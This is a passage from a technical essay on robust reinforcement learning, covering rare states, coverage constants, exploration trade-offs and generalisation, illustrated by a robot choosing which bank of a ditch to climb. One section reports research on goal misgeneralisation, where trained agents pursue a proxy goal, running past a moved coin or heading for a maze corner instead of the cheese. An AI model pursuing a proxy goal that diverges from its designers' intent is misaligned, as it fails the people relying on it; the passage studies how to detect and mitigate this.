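An exploratory policy is nevertheless easier to check for than a small C_vr. A designer with a complete list of states and actions can run the policy and count how often each state-action pair occurs. Pairs with hundreds of visits are clearly not the problem. A pair with no visits may be very rare or impossible to reach, and the designer cannot tell which from the count.

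Jiao and Li's algorithm needs a value for μ_min before it starts, because its step sizes and the number of samples for each threshold update both depend on that value. If the user sets it too high, the rarest pairs will not collect enough samples to finish estimating their thresholds. If the true μ_min is zero, no setting will work.

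## Can a better way of gathering data supply what is missing?

A state can be rare in training because few sequences of actions lead to it, or because reaching it depends on chance. Better exploration solves the first problem, but the second requires a different source of data.

### Actions and chance

Suppose a robot has to get through 20 doors in a row, each with two handles. One handle opens the door and the other ends the episode. A robot that picks handles at random gets through all the doors about once in a million episodes.

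An optimistic learner does much better. It gives every untried handle the highest possible value, so it avoids a handle only after that handle has failed. Each failed episode rules out one of the 20 wrong handles, so the learner reaches the last room by its 21st episode at the latest and can return there in any later episode.

If we replace the doors with the earlier chain of 20 coin flips, a learner again reaches the end about once in a million episodes. No exploration bonus can change that, because the learner's actions don't affect the coins.

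The two cases differ in the highest probability of reaching the state in training under any policy. This probability is 1 for the room behind the doors and about one in a million for the end of the chain. Jin and colleagues' reward-free exploration can come close to this maximum but cannot raise it.

C_vr does not distinguish the two cases, because it compares training with the worst case for the same policy. Suppose the robot beside the ditch can walk in the middle of the path, where it falls once in a million episodes, or along the edge, where it falls half the time. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, the policy that walks in the middle makes C_vr at least 100,000. But the robot could learn about the banks in a few dozen episodes by walking along the edge.

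If there is no such action, the designer has to change how the robot gets into the ditch. They can start the simulator there, vary the ground at random between episodes (domain randomisation), or let an opponent push the robot (adversarial training). With success rates of 0.9 and 0.2, ten attempts on one bank were enough to tell which bank is better. The table shows the average number of runs needed to get those ten attempts.

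| Source of data | Chance of being in the ditch at step 2 | Runs for ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Walking in the middle | 0.000001 | 10 million |
| Walking along the edge | 0.5 | 20 |
| Randomised ground, slippery in some episodes | 0.05 | 200 |
| Opponent that can add 0.1 to the chance of a fall | 0.1 | 100 |
| Starting in the ditch | 1 | 10 |

### Restarting the simulator

A simulator that can start a run in any chosen state is a generative model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples a robust learner needs from one. Their method draws the same number of next states for every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and applies the robust Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. For total-variation sets, the total number of samples is, apart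 from constants and logarithms,

SA / [(1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, ρ} ε²]

With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 10 million, or 100,000 for each action in each state. The formula does not depend on how rare a state is.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof resembles the argument about the unreachable ditch. It compares two worlds that differ in which of two actions is better, but here the learner gets samples of both actions.

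An ordinary learner with the same generative model needs about SA / [(1 − γ)³ε²] samples, which is also 10 million here. Robustness under total variation therefore requires no extra samples, and with ρ = 0.5 the robust learner needs only 2 million. Under chi-squared with a radius of about 1, however, the robust problem needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the ordinary one, or ten times as many in this example.

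This is the reverse of the online case, where total variation was much harder than chi-squared for a single rare event. With a generative model, the difficulty depends on how much the worst case magnifies small errors in the estimates. Total variation adds ρ to the chance of a fall, so an error of 0.0003 in the nominal chance stays an error of 0.0003. A chi-squared radius of 0.1 raises a chance of 0.0001 to 0.0033 and a chance of 0.0004 to 0.0067, so the same error becomes more than eleven times as large.

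The method needs a complete list of states, and a designer who never thought of the ditch cannot start the robot there. It also collects as many samples from a pit, where no decision matters, as from the ditch.

### Changing the training environment

*RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, separates methods that change how a learner uses its experience from methods that change the distribution of experience available to it. Only the second group can add visits to states the learner rarely reaches.

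Domain randomisation belongs to that group. If the ground is dry in half of the episodes and slippery enough in the other half to cause a fall one time in ten, the robot falls in about 5% of episodes. But the designer has to vary something that can put the robot in the ditch. Changing the weight of the robot's load does not help if only ice causes falls, and adding ice does not help if the simulated path has a fence that keeps the robot out of the ditch.

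In adversarial training, an opponent learns to lower the robot's reward by disturbing it within some limit. If the limit matches the robust set, a successful opponent sends the robot into the ditch about as often as the worst case would. Because the opponent's actions can cause a fall, it can find a state by exploring, like the room behind the doors, even if the robot can reach that state only by chance. The opponent may take a while to find the robot's weak points, though. With two ditches, it might keep pushing the robot into one until the robot copes well there, and only then discover that the other is worse.

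The support for adversarial training is mostly experimental. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites a series of deep-learning papers in which robustly trained policies did better in real environments. Lu and colleagues observe that such successes usually come from trial and error in a training environment.

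Both methods can also make the robot too cautious. If the learner treats the randomised simulator as its nominal environment, the chance of a fall is already 0.05. Adding a radius of 0.1 then prepares the robot for a 0.15 chance of falling, when the designer intended only 0.1. It is better to use the altered simulator to learn about the banks and keep the original simulator's estimate of how often the robot falls.

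Importance sampling keeps these two things apart. The designer makes a rare event more common in the simulator, then gives each run a weight equal to its original probability divided by its new one. The designer needs these weights to estimate how often the robot ends up in the ditch, but not to learn about the banks, because what happens in the ditch after a given action does not depend on how the robot got there.

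In the earlier chain of 20 coin flips, raising the chance of continuing from 0.5 to 0.95 at each flip lets about 36% of runs reach the end. Each of those runs gets a weight of (0.5/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Estimating the original chance of reaching the end to within about 10% then takes roughly 180 weighted runs, compared with about 105 million ordinary ones. Accelerated testing of driverless cars relies on the same idea.

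The designer has to know the original probabilities and choose the new ones carefully. In this example, a run that stops at the first flip has a weight of 10 but occurs only one time in 20. A small sample therefore gives a poor estimate of the average reward, which depends mostly on early stops.

Weights also do not help with data that the designer has already collected in the usual way. If a million ordinary episodes include no falls, the learner has no fall to weight. If they include one, the learner can give it a weight of 100,000 to match the worst case, but it still has only one attempt at a bank to learn from.

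### A wrong model of the ditch

All these methods draw more samples from the simulator, so the learner learns about the simulated ditch. Suppose the designer accidentally swapped its banks. In the simulator, the left bank works with probability 0.9, but in reality it works with probability 0.2 and the right bank works with probability 0.9.

After ten attempts, the robot will almost certainly prefer the left bank, and every further sample makes it more confident. A robot that had never seen the ditch and guessed at random would do better, because it would be right half the time.

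A larger radius does not correct the mistake, because the robust set is still centred on the simulator. With ρ = 0.7, the set is just large enough to include the real ditch. But the worst-case success rate is 0.2 for the left bank and 0 for the right, so the robot still prefers the left.

Designers are especially likely to model rare states incorrectly because they have few real records to check their models against. In *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024) add that real environments change over time and sensors wear out, so even a high-fidelity simulator is not enough. To correct the model of the ditch, the designer needs measurements, a person who knows the place, or records of real robots that fell in.

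### Using existing records

A fixed dataset can contain falls that the robot will never experience in its own training. Shi and colleagues show that 1/μ_min replaces SA in their formula when a learner works from such a dataset, where μ_min is the share of records that show the rarest state-action pair. With the earlier values of γ, ρ and ε, the learner needs about 100,000/μ_min records. That is 10 million if the records are spread evenly over the 100 pairs, as with a generative model, but 200 billion if only one record in two million shows an attempt on the left bank.

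This requirement covers every state and action, including those that a good policy would never use. Blanchet and colleagues need data only about what the best robust policy does, but in every environment in the robust set. They measure coverage with the coefficient

C* = largest value of Σ d̃(s, a)² / d(s, a)

where d(s, a) is the probability that a recorded episode contains action a in state s at a given step, and d̃(s, a) is the corresponding probability for the best robust policy in a permitted environment. The sum is over states and actions, and the largest value is over steps and environments.

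For the one-in-a-million ditch, suppose the recorded robot walked in the middle of the path and picked each bank with equal probability. The worst case has d̃ = 0.1 for the better bank and the records have d = 0.0000005, so C* is about 20,000. If the robot had walked along the edge in half of the recorded episodes, C* would be 2. The bound on the learner's error is proportional to √(C*/n), where n is the number of episodes, so the second dataset can be 10,000 times smaller and give the same guarantee.

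Changing the recorded policy helps only if the new policy can make falls more common, for example by walking along an edge. The theory assumes that the records come from the nominal environment, so changing the policy does not help if falls there depend only on chance. If falls never happen there, C* is infinite.

The method is called double pessimism because it assumes the worst case twice. Suppose the records are consistent with any success rate from 0.6 to 0.95 on the left bank. The learner assumes the lowest rate, 0.6, then subtracts ρ = 0.1 to allow for the shift, which leaves 0.5. More records narrow the range of consistent rates, but the learner still has to subtract the same ρ.

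In *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Xu find a similar requirement for problems where a short list of features describes each state and action. Their error bound also takes the worst case over the whole robust set, so the dataset must be informative about whatever the best robust policy encounters under any model in that set. They prove a lower bound of nearly the same form, which suggests that the requirement is not just a product of their method.

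A hybrid learner combines a fixed dataset with its own online practice. For the purely offline method of Panaganti and colleagues, the dataset has to cover what every policy does in every environment of the robust set. With online practice added, the dataset only has to cover what the best robust policy does in the nominal environment. The learner can fill some gaps in the dataset by choosing different actions during practice. But both kinds of data come from the nominal environment, and the definition of the robust set excludes next states that are impossible there.

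Records from another place may include many more falls, but the ditch there may be different. In the simulations in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026), a method that merged old and new data did much worse when the two environments differed greatly. When it had many old records, it relied on the old model and hardly explored. A method with safeguards fell back on online learning when the old data were uninformative. But online learning gives the robot almost no data about the ditch.

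The paper recommends broadening or randomising the policy that collects the data if the designer expects the environments to differ greatly. This is easy to arrange, but only before the data is collected.

### What exploration costs

Even when a robot can reach the ditch on purpose, it may lose reward by doing so. In the three-step problem, suppose a robot walks along the edge at the first step and then tries the left bank. It earns 0.55 less per episode than a robot that stays in the middle if the left bank is the better one, and 0.9 less if it is not. Over twenty such episodes, it loses 11 or 18 units of reward.

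These episodes also add at most about 19 to the robust regret. A robot that never learns about the banks has an expected robust regret of at least 0.035 per episode in one of the two worlds, so within 600 episodes its expected total exceeds what the detour adds.

An optimistic learner may still not walk along the edge. The ditch gives no reward at step 2, so it is worth at most 1 there whichever bank is better, while the path is worth 1.9 even in the worst case. A learner that knows the rewards can calculate this without ever falling in, so it has no reason to go near the ditch. With a cruder exploration bonus, it might walk along the edge for a while, but only until it is sure that the ditch is worse than the path, and by then it may still not have learned which bank to climb.

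*The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (Xu, Zhang and Murphy, 2024) analyses this conflict in bandit problems. A learner acts for T steps, trying to earn as much reward as possible, and then chooses a fixed policy for a second task. Its cumulative regret, CR, is the total reward it loses in the first task. Its simple regret, SR, is the average loss per step of the policy it chooses for the second.

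In one of their examples, the first task for a health app might reward messages that lead to healthy behaviour. The researchers then notice that users have stopped responding and change the reward to account for the response rate. The data from the first task may contain little information about messages that did poorly under the old reward, even if they are the best under the new one.

In a simple version, one action is known to be worth 0.5 in both tasks. The other is worth 0.25 in the first task, and in the second it is slightly better or slightly worse than 0.5. Trying the second action n times costs 0.25n in the first task and determines its value in the second only to within about 1/√n. The lost reward grows with n and the remaining error shrinks with √n, so a learner that wants to halve the error has to give up four times as much reward. The general result is that, for the hardest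 problems of this kind,

E[SR] × √E[CR] ≥ a positive constant

Good bandit algorithms keep CR to about √T. The result implies that their SR is then at least about T^(−1/4), whereas a learner that spends the whole first task exploring can reach T^(−1/2). After a million steps, ignoring constants, these values are about 0.03 and 0.001. The conflict disappears if the two tasks are the same, because the actions worth knowing about in the second task are then those that earn well in the first.

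Xu and colleagues prove the same inequality for a case where the tasks are the same but the average rewards may shift by up to a limit Δ. They use a slightly different notion of robustness, judging a policy by its worst-case regret rather than its worst-case reward. Suppose the first of two actions is better by 0.1 and Δ is 0.2. The best robust policy then chooses the first action 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. These proportions depend on the exact gap between the actions, so the learner needs an accurate estimate of the worse action's value, but a learner that minimises its losses soon stops trying that action.

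The remedy is random exploration. If a learner acts at random for a share α of the first task, CR is at most about αT and SR at most about 1/√(αT), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. The best share depends on how long the second policy will be used. If it will run for a million steps, the best share in theory is 100% when the first task has 10,000 steps or fewer, and 1% when it has a million. When the first task has more than 100 million steps, no extra exploration is necessary.

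In their simulations, the average regret of UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, shrank towards zero in the first task, while its simple regret in the second stayed constant. Adding 10% random exploration reversed this pattern.

Random exploration always produces the missing data for a bandit learner, which can try any action at any time, but it would produce none on a path where the robot can only keep walking forward. The conflict also matters less in a simulator, where lost reward harms nobody and the designer can let the robot explore freely. It matters most when the training itself involves patients or customers.

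### Caution during training

Exploration can also be dangerous at the start, when the learner's estimates are poor. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) proposes a method that starts cautiously and explores more over time. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and updates it with Bayes' rule. To value an action, it takes a quantile of the average future reward under this distribution. A low quantile gives a pessimistic estimate, and a high one works like an exploration bonus. The quantile starts low and rises over time, and it rises sooner for actions the learner has seldom tried.

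They tested the method on RiverSwim, in which a swimmer can collect a reward of 0.005 near the start or swim against the current to a much larger reward at the far end. The swimmer rarely reaches the far end, for the same reason that a learner rarely reaches the room behind the doors. With ten states, three versions with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. The version with a rising quantile reached the far end.

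In a variant of Frozen Lake, a shortcut led to a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9, and the agent got out of a hole with probability only 0.2 per step. Here the rising quantile had lower regret than a method that samples one plausible environment at a time and acts as if it were the true one. A fixed quantile of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3, so too much caution could worsen performance even in a dangerous environment. All these results are averages over 100 runs.

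Song and colleagues prove that the method's regret, averaged over the learner's initial beliefs, grows at most as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for regret relative to the best policy in the true environment and for regret relative to a robust value, which they calculate with a fixed low quantile. A parameter δ sets how cautious the learner is at the start, and this caution adds a term proportional to δSA√T to the first bound.

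In these results, robustness means protection against errors in the learner's estimates of its training environment. If the learner keeps visiting every state, the gap between a policy's cautious value and its true value shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. A robot that knew the training path perfectly would have no caution left, even if the real path were more slippery. The √T bound also holds for a robot that never falls in training and learns nothing about the banks, because a wrong choice about what to do there doesn't lower its training reward.

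## Does generalising from familiar states escape the argument?

So far we have assumed that the robot can learn about the ditch only by falling into it. This is the most questionable premise of the impossibility proofs. A real ditch obeys the same physics as the path beside it, and a robot that has climbed hundreds of muddy slopes should have learned something about muddy banks before it first falls in. Most modern systems also use neural networks, which estimate the values of all states with the same weights instead of storing a separate value for each state. Experience in one state therefore changes the estimates for others.

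The theorem of Lu and colleagues does rule out such links between states, but its proof needs only two environments. If two of the training environments a designer considers possible produce the same training data, and no single policy has a good robust value in both, then no learner can guarantee a good robust value, however it generalises. The earlier coin-flip argument applies unchanged. Generalisation can solve the problem only if environments that match in the familiar states also share a good action in the rare one.

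### A ditch with familiar banks

Suppose the robot can see how steep and how muddy a bank is, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and its chance of climbing the bank is

success = 1 − a × slope − b × mud

The numbers a and b are unknown but the same everywhere. The left bank is steep and dry (slope 1, mud 0), and the right bank is gentle and muddy (slope 0, mud 1). In one of the original example's two worlds, a is 0.1 and b is 0.8, so the left bank works with probability 0.9 and the right with 0.2. In the other, a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, so the rates are swapped.

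The robot still never reaches the ditch in training, but its path now crosses humps that follow the same formula. On a dry hump with slope 0.5, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 in the left-bank world and 0.6 in the right-bank world. If the robot makes 20 attempts and concludes that the left bank is better when at least 17 succeed, it will be wrong about 1.6% of the time in either world. The robot can therefore learn which bank to climb without entering the ditch.

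If a and b could be any numbers, the robot would also need a second kind of hump, such as one with slope 0.5 and mud 0.5, because two unknowns require two equations. In general, visits to other states provide information about a rare state if its parameters are a known function of quantities that the learner can estimate in those other states.

### A direction missing from the data

Now suppose every hump in training is exactly as muddy as it is steep. If both features equal x, the success rate is 1 − (a + b)x, which is 1 − 0.9x in both worlds. The robot can learn a + b to any accuracy, but the choice of bank depends on a − b. The training data again have the same distribution in both worlds, so the expected robust regret is again at least 0.035 per episode in one of them.

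On a graph of mud against slope, the humps all lie on a diagonal line through the origin, and the two banks differ in the direction perpendicular to it. For a linear formula, the squared error in estimating a combination v of the unknown weights is roughly proportional to

vᵀ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ v

where xᵢ is the list of features in observation i. The error grows without limit as the data's spread in the direction v shrinks to zero. The table shows how many attempts the robot needs to choose the better bank with about 98% confidence. In the middle two rows, half of the humps are slightly steeper than they are muddy, and half are the reverse.

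| Humps in training | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Dry, with slope 0.5 | 20 |
| Slope and mud near 0.5, differing by 0.02 | 23,000 |
| Slope and mud near 0.5, differing by 0.002 | 2.3 million |
| Slope and mud always equal | No number is enough |

A feature can also be missing from the training data altogether. Suppose the left bank is frosty, no hump in training is, and frost lowers the chance of success by an unknown amount c. Even if the robot knows that a is 0.1 and b is 0.8, the left bank is better only if c is below 0.7. A common way to fit such formulas is to add a small penalty for large weights. This would set c to zero, because every value of c fits the data equally well, and the robot would choose the left bank as if frost made no difference.

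Using the formula means assuming that the ditch follows the same rule as the humps. A designer who understands the physics may have good reason to believe this, but data from the humps cannot confirm it.

### Counting unknown facts instead of states

*Inexperienced RL Agents Can't Get It Right* (Fraser and Létourneau, 2022) shows how much depends on the list of possible environments. It studies ordinary regret, with no shift after training. In its family of environments, each of n states comes in two versions, independently of the other states, which gives 2ⁿ environments. Whatever an agent does in a state loses more than α in one version and at most α in the other. Every policy spends about ν/n of its time in each of these states.

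Suppose the agent has taken N steps, fewer than n, and let ε = 1 − N/n. In some environment of the family, the policy it has learned then has an average regret per step of at least

εαν/2

The bound holds even if we consider only environments that agree with everything the agent has seen.

For example, suppose a corridor has 100 rooms with two levers in each, one giving a reward of 0.4 and the other giving nothing. After 60 steps the agent knows 60 rooms, and 2⁴⁰ environments still fit its experience. The bound is 0.08 per step, or 8 units over the whole corridor, which is what the agent would lose on average by guessing in the other 40 rooms. If the family instead contained only two environments, one where the left lever always gives the reward and one where the right lever does, the agent would know which lever to pull in every room after a single pull.

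Fraser and Létourneau also extend the corridor to a branching tree, in which each action leads to a different branch but the rewarded action depends only on the level. With 20 levels, the tree has about a million decision points but only 20 unknown facts. An agent that knows the rewarded action depends only on the level can learn all 20 in one run, while an agent that treats each decision point separately would know almost nothing after the same run.

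Generalisation can therefore make a huge environment easy to learn. But a single run reveals all 20 of the tree's facts, whereas training never reveals the one unknown fact in the original ditch problem.

### What the linear theory assumes

The simplest robust learning theory with generalisation uses linear models. Each next-state distribution is a weighted average of d basic distributions. The learner knows the weights for every state and action, so it only has to estimate the basic distributions. The robust set allows each basic distribution to shift by up to ρ.

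Liu and Xu (2024) studied this model in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, and Liu, Wang and Xu (2024) followed with *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, the resulting robust regret for total variation is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

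dH × min{H, 1/ρ} × √K

and the lower bound is smaller by a factor of only √H. The number of states does not appear, so the bound is the same for 25 states as for 25 billion.

The impossibility result can still hold when d is small, however. A table is a special case of a linear model, with one feature for each state-action pair, so the original two-state example has d = 4, and its robust regret still grows in proportion to K. The linear results avoid this contradiction because they assume fail-states. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this form of the assumption to Liu and Xu, and say that the linear results depend on strong coverage conditions.

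### Counting surprises in training

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* extends the theory to other classes of functions and is intended for use with neural networks. The class must be complete, meaning that putting any of its functions into the robust Bellman equation gives a function that is also in the class.

The paper measures difficulty by the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. A Bellman error is the difference between an estimated value and the value that the robust Bellman equation gives when we apply it to the estimates for the next step. Suppose the learner has run n policies, whose visits follow the distributions μ₁ to μₙ, and a new policy's visits would follow μ. The new policy cannot reveal much that is new if every possible error function ξ satisfies

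|average of ξ under μ| ≤ ε + √(Σ (average of ξ under μᵢ)²)

The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each policy breaks this rule, and so could reveal an error that the earlier ones missed. It is at most of order SA for a table and about d for a linear model. If it is small, few policies in training can reveal new errors in this way. The regret bound is proportional to the square root of the product of this dimension and K.

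Ghosh, Atia and Wang present the absence of a coverage assumption as an advantage. But the dimension reflects only surprises that can occur in training, so a ditch that the robot never reaches in training adds nothing to it, even if the robot may often fall in later.

The total variation result assumes fail-states. The chi-squared and KL results rely on the robust set containing no transitions that are impossible in training. The earlier chain of coin flips also contradicts the chi-squared bound.

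The problem is in the first step of the proof, which bounds robust regret by the average Bellman error over the states the policy visits in training. Suppose the robot falls into the ditch once in a million episodes, and a KL shift with radius 0.1 raises the chance of a fall to 0.012. In the ditch, the right action earns 0.5 and the wrong one earns nothing. A learner that has never tried the wrong action may estimate its value at 0.5 and choose it. The average error over training visits is then 0.0000005 per episode, but the robust regret is 0.006, or 12,000 times as large.

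This problem does not arise with fail-states, because each state where a decision matters then occurs no more often in the worst case than in training.

### The coverage constant returns

In their later work on several learners (September 2026), Ghosh and colleagues keep the fail-states and add a coverage constant, C_cov, for total variation. C_cov is a limit on how much more often any policy can, in the worst case, visit a state and take a given combination of actions there than the learner did on average in its earlier training episodes. One term in their bound on the amount of training is proportional to the square of C_cov, so if C_cov is 100,000, that term is 10 billion times as large as it would be with perfect coverage.

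C_cov is more demanding than the visitation ratio, C_vr, because it compares any policy with what the learner has done so far, whereas C_vr compares the same policy in two environments. The definition of C_cov applies from the second episode onwards, so C_cov can be finite only if the learner's first policy already tries every combination of actions that some other policy might use. C_cov can therefore be infinite even when the robust set contains no new transitions, although Ghosh and colleagues say that this condition always makes it finite. The condition restricts only what the environment can do and does not ensure that the learner has tried the actions.

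Ghosh and colleagues leave C_cov out of their chi-squared and KL bounds and instead state that some absolute constant limits how much more common a state can become under these shifts. In the chain of h coin flips, a state can become 2ʰ times as common, so no single constant works for chains of every length.

Their regret bound also contains a "decoupling coefficient", which measures how well small training errors guarantee small worst-case errors. In the chain, training errors can be almost zero while worst-case errors stay large, so the coefficient grows exponentially with h. This disproves, in general, the claim that for a table the coefficient is at most of the order of the number of states times the number of joint actions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

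The bounds for linear models and a broader class called bilinear models assume feature coverage, which means that the worst case must not depend much more heavily on any direction in feature space than the training data do. The humps that were always as muddy as they were steep violate this condition. Knowing the features can remove the number of states from the bound, but the learner still needs data in the directions that matter after the shift.

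### Where networks have succeeded

Ghosh, Atia and Wang tested their single-learner method on CartPole, a standard problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They trained neural networks for 500 episodes under normal conditions, then changed the length of the pole, weakened the pushes or replaced some actions with random ones. With poles from a quarter to twice the normal length, their robust agent's reward stayed near the maximum of 500, while the best of the ordinary agents earned between about 330 and 480. The robust agent also often did better than OPROVI-TV, which learns from a table.

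These are averages over three training runs with 20 test episodes each, and the robust agent was tuned separately for each kind of change, which favours it. CartPole also suits generalisation. A pole that leans a little further follows the same equations, and the episode ends when the pole falls, so the agent never has to choose an action in the worst state.

In the experiment with several learners, four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. In training, they fall into a trap 60% of the time if all four take the risk, and proportionally less often if fewer do. When the researchers raised the chance for four risk-takers to 100%, the average reward of ordinary agents fell from 0.392 to 0.063, while that of robust agents fell only from 0.338 to 0.277. Each agent also sees a random number that affects nothing. A network can learn to ignore this number, whereas a table needs separate data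 for each value.

Both experiments support the idea that networks can apply what they learn in one state to similar states, but neither includes a rare state in which the right action depends on something that can't be learned from familiar states.

### What a network does when training leaves the answer open

Research on goal misgeneralisation studies a similar gap, but the missing information is about the goal instead of the transitions. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that pursued the coin and one that simply ran to the end would have earned the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

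Unlike a random guess about which bank to climb, this behaviour followed a consistent rule that the agent learned in training. The rewards did not determine which rule it would learn, so the rule must have come from the network and the training method. Good performance in training did not show whether it was the intended rule.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. Scale the rewards so that the total reward is between 0 and 1. In a distinguishing level, a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal can lose more than C of the intended reward. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β their share after deployment.

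Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose it may return any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than βC after deployment. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, this policy loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.45 after deployment.

The shares α and β are analogous to p and p̃, the chances of falling into the ditch in training and in the worst case. As long as α is positive, the data contain some evidence about the intended goal that more exact training could use. If α is zero, even perfect training may return the policy that goes to the corner.

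The theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, not how likely it is. It did occur under domain randomisation in experiments with randomly generated grid mazes. The researchers compared this with training in which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning its reward falls furthest short of the best possible on that level. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can move the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it.

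In theory, this solves the problem, because any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable is also within ε of the best average reward after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. In practice, the regret-based methods misgeneralised less than domain randomisation, but they still sometimes misgeneralised. The more advanced ones failed less often.

The researchers also show that an adversary that minimises the agent's reward can fail when some levels offer little reward to any policy. Such an adversary would likewise send the robot into the pit beside the path, where it learns nothing about the banks. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing from the pit, because every policy does equally badly there, so it would put the robot in the ditch instead.

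For this to work, the adversary must be able to create distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both as assumptions. If a simulator can only place the coin at the end of the level, the adversary cannot create a level that exposes the agent's mistake.

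## What can a learner guarantee without the missing information?

Even when no simulator, dataset or physical law shows which bank of the ditch is better, the designer still has to decide what the robot will do if it falls in.

### Tossing a coin

In the original two-state example, a policy that picks the better bank with probability x has a robust value of 2.72 + 0.07x, by a formula from Lu and colleagues' impossibility proof. The designer can choose how often the robot tries the left bank, but not which bank is better. The table shows how much robust value each choice loses per episode.

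| Choice in the ditch | Loss if left is better | Loss if right is better | Average loss if left has a 90% chance of being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Left 90% of the time | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| Fair coin | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Always right | 0.07 | 0 | 0.063 |

Choosing by a fair coin flip halves the greatest possible loss, to 0.035. The earlier lower bound implies that no policy can guarantee a smaller loss, however long the robot practises.

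The best odds depend on how much the robot loses from each mistake. If it lost 0.21 by wrongly choosing the left bank and still lost 0.07 by wrongly choosing the right bank, it should choose the left bank only a quarter of the time. It would then lose 0.0525 on average in either world.

If a designer enlarges the robust set to contain both worlds, and uses a separate set for each state and action, the enlarged set also contains an environment where both banks are bad. Every policy then has a robust value of 2.72, so the robust regret is zero and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either bank or a coin flip between them.

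### Betting on a prior

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible world. If the left bank has a 90% chance of being better, always choosing it gives the lowest average loss, 0.007. Choosing it only 90% of the time raises that loss, because the robot then sometimes picks the bank that is probably worse.

The learner therefore has a best action even though training data cannot change its probabilities. Its average regret still grows in proportion to the number of episodes, reaching 7,000 after a million.

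*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a simple example in which an agent cannot detect this kind of regret. The agent has two actions. In one possible environment, the first gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, and in the other environment the rewards are swapped. The agent never sees its reward, and all its observations are identical.

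One might replace the hidden reward with its average given everything the agent has observed. With even prior odds, that average is always 1/2. The replacement leaves the expected total reward of every policy unchanged, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. But it does change the regret. With a discount factor of γ, the best possible totals are

with the averaged reward: ½ × 1/(1 − γ)

with the true reward, for an agent that knows the environment: ½ + γ/(1 − γ)

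The start state gives a reward of 1/2 in both cases, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted totals are 50 and 99.5. The agent has no regret and nothing left to learn when measured against 50, but against 99.5 it loses 1/2 at every step after the first, before discounting.

Kosoy's remedy is to allow only rewards that some experiment could estimate. That works for a reward with no observable consequences, but it doesn't solve the ditch problem, where a suitable experiment exists that the robot cannot perform in training. Anyone watching the robot after the move could see whether it climbed out, and the designer has good reason to care.

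### A fallback of known value

The robot has to guess only if it has to choose a bank. Suppose the designer installs a winch that engineers can test without waiting for the robot to fall in. If the ditch is worth w at step 2 to a robot that uses the winch, even in the worst case, the robust value at the start is

2.71 + 0.1w

whichever bank is better. With w = 0.6 this is 2.77, or 0.02 less than with the better bank. The coin gives 2.755. The winch beats the coin whenever w is above 0.45.

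An emergency stop that ends the episode without further reward has w = 0. Its robust value is 2.71, lower than the 2.72 from choosing the worse bank every time, so stopping makes sense only if a wrong choice can do real harm. If trying the worse bank wrecked the robot and gave a reward of −5, choosing a bank by coin flip in the ditch would be worth −2.1 on average, so stopping would be better.

A compulsory stop makes the ditch a fail-state, so the vanishing minimal value assumption holds and robust regret can shrink to zero. But regret is then measured only against policies that also have to stop, so the 0.08 that the robot gives up relative to the better bank no longer counts.

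### An emergency state in inventory control

Lu and colleagues use such a state in a model of a shop that orders a single product. Each state in the model is the number of units in stock, with negative numbers representing a backlog of unfilled orders. In each period the shop decides how many units to order, and then random demand arrives. The shop incurs a fixed cost per order and further costs for each unit in stock or in backlog. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of the period's cost to the maximum cost. If the backlog passes a threshold, the shop enters an emergency state and incurs the maximum cost in every remaining period.

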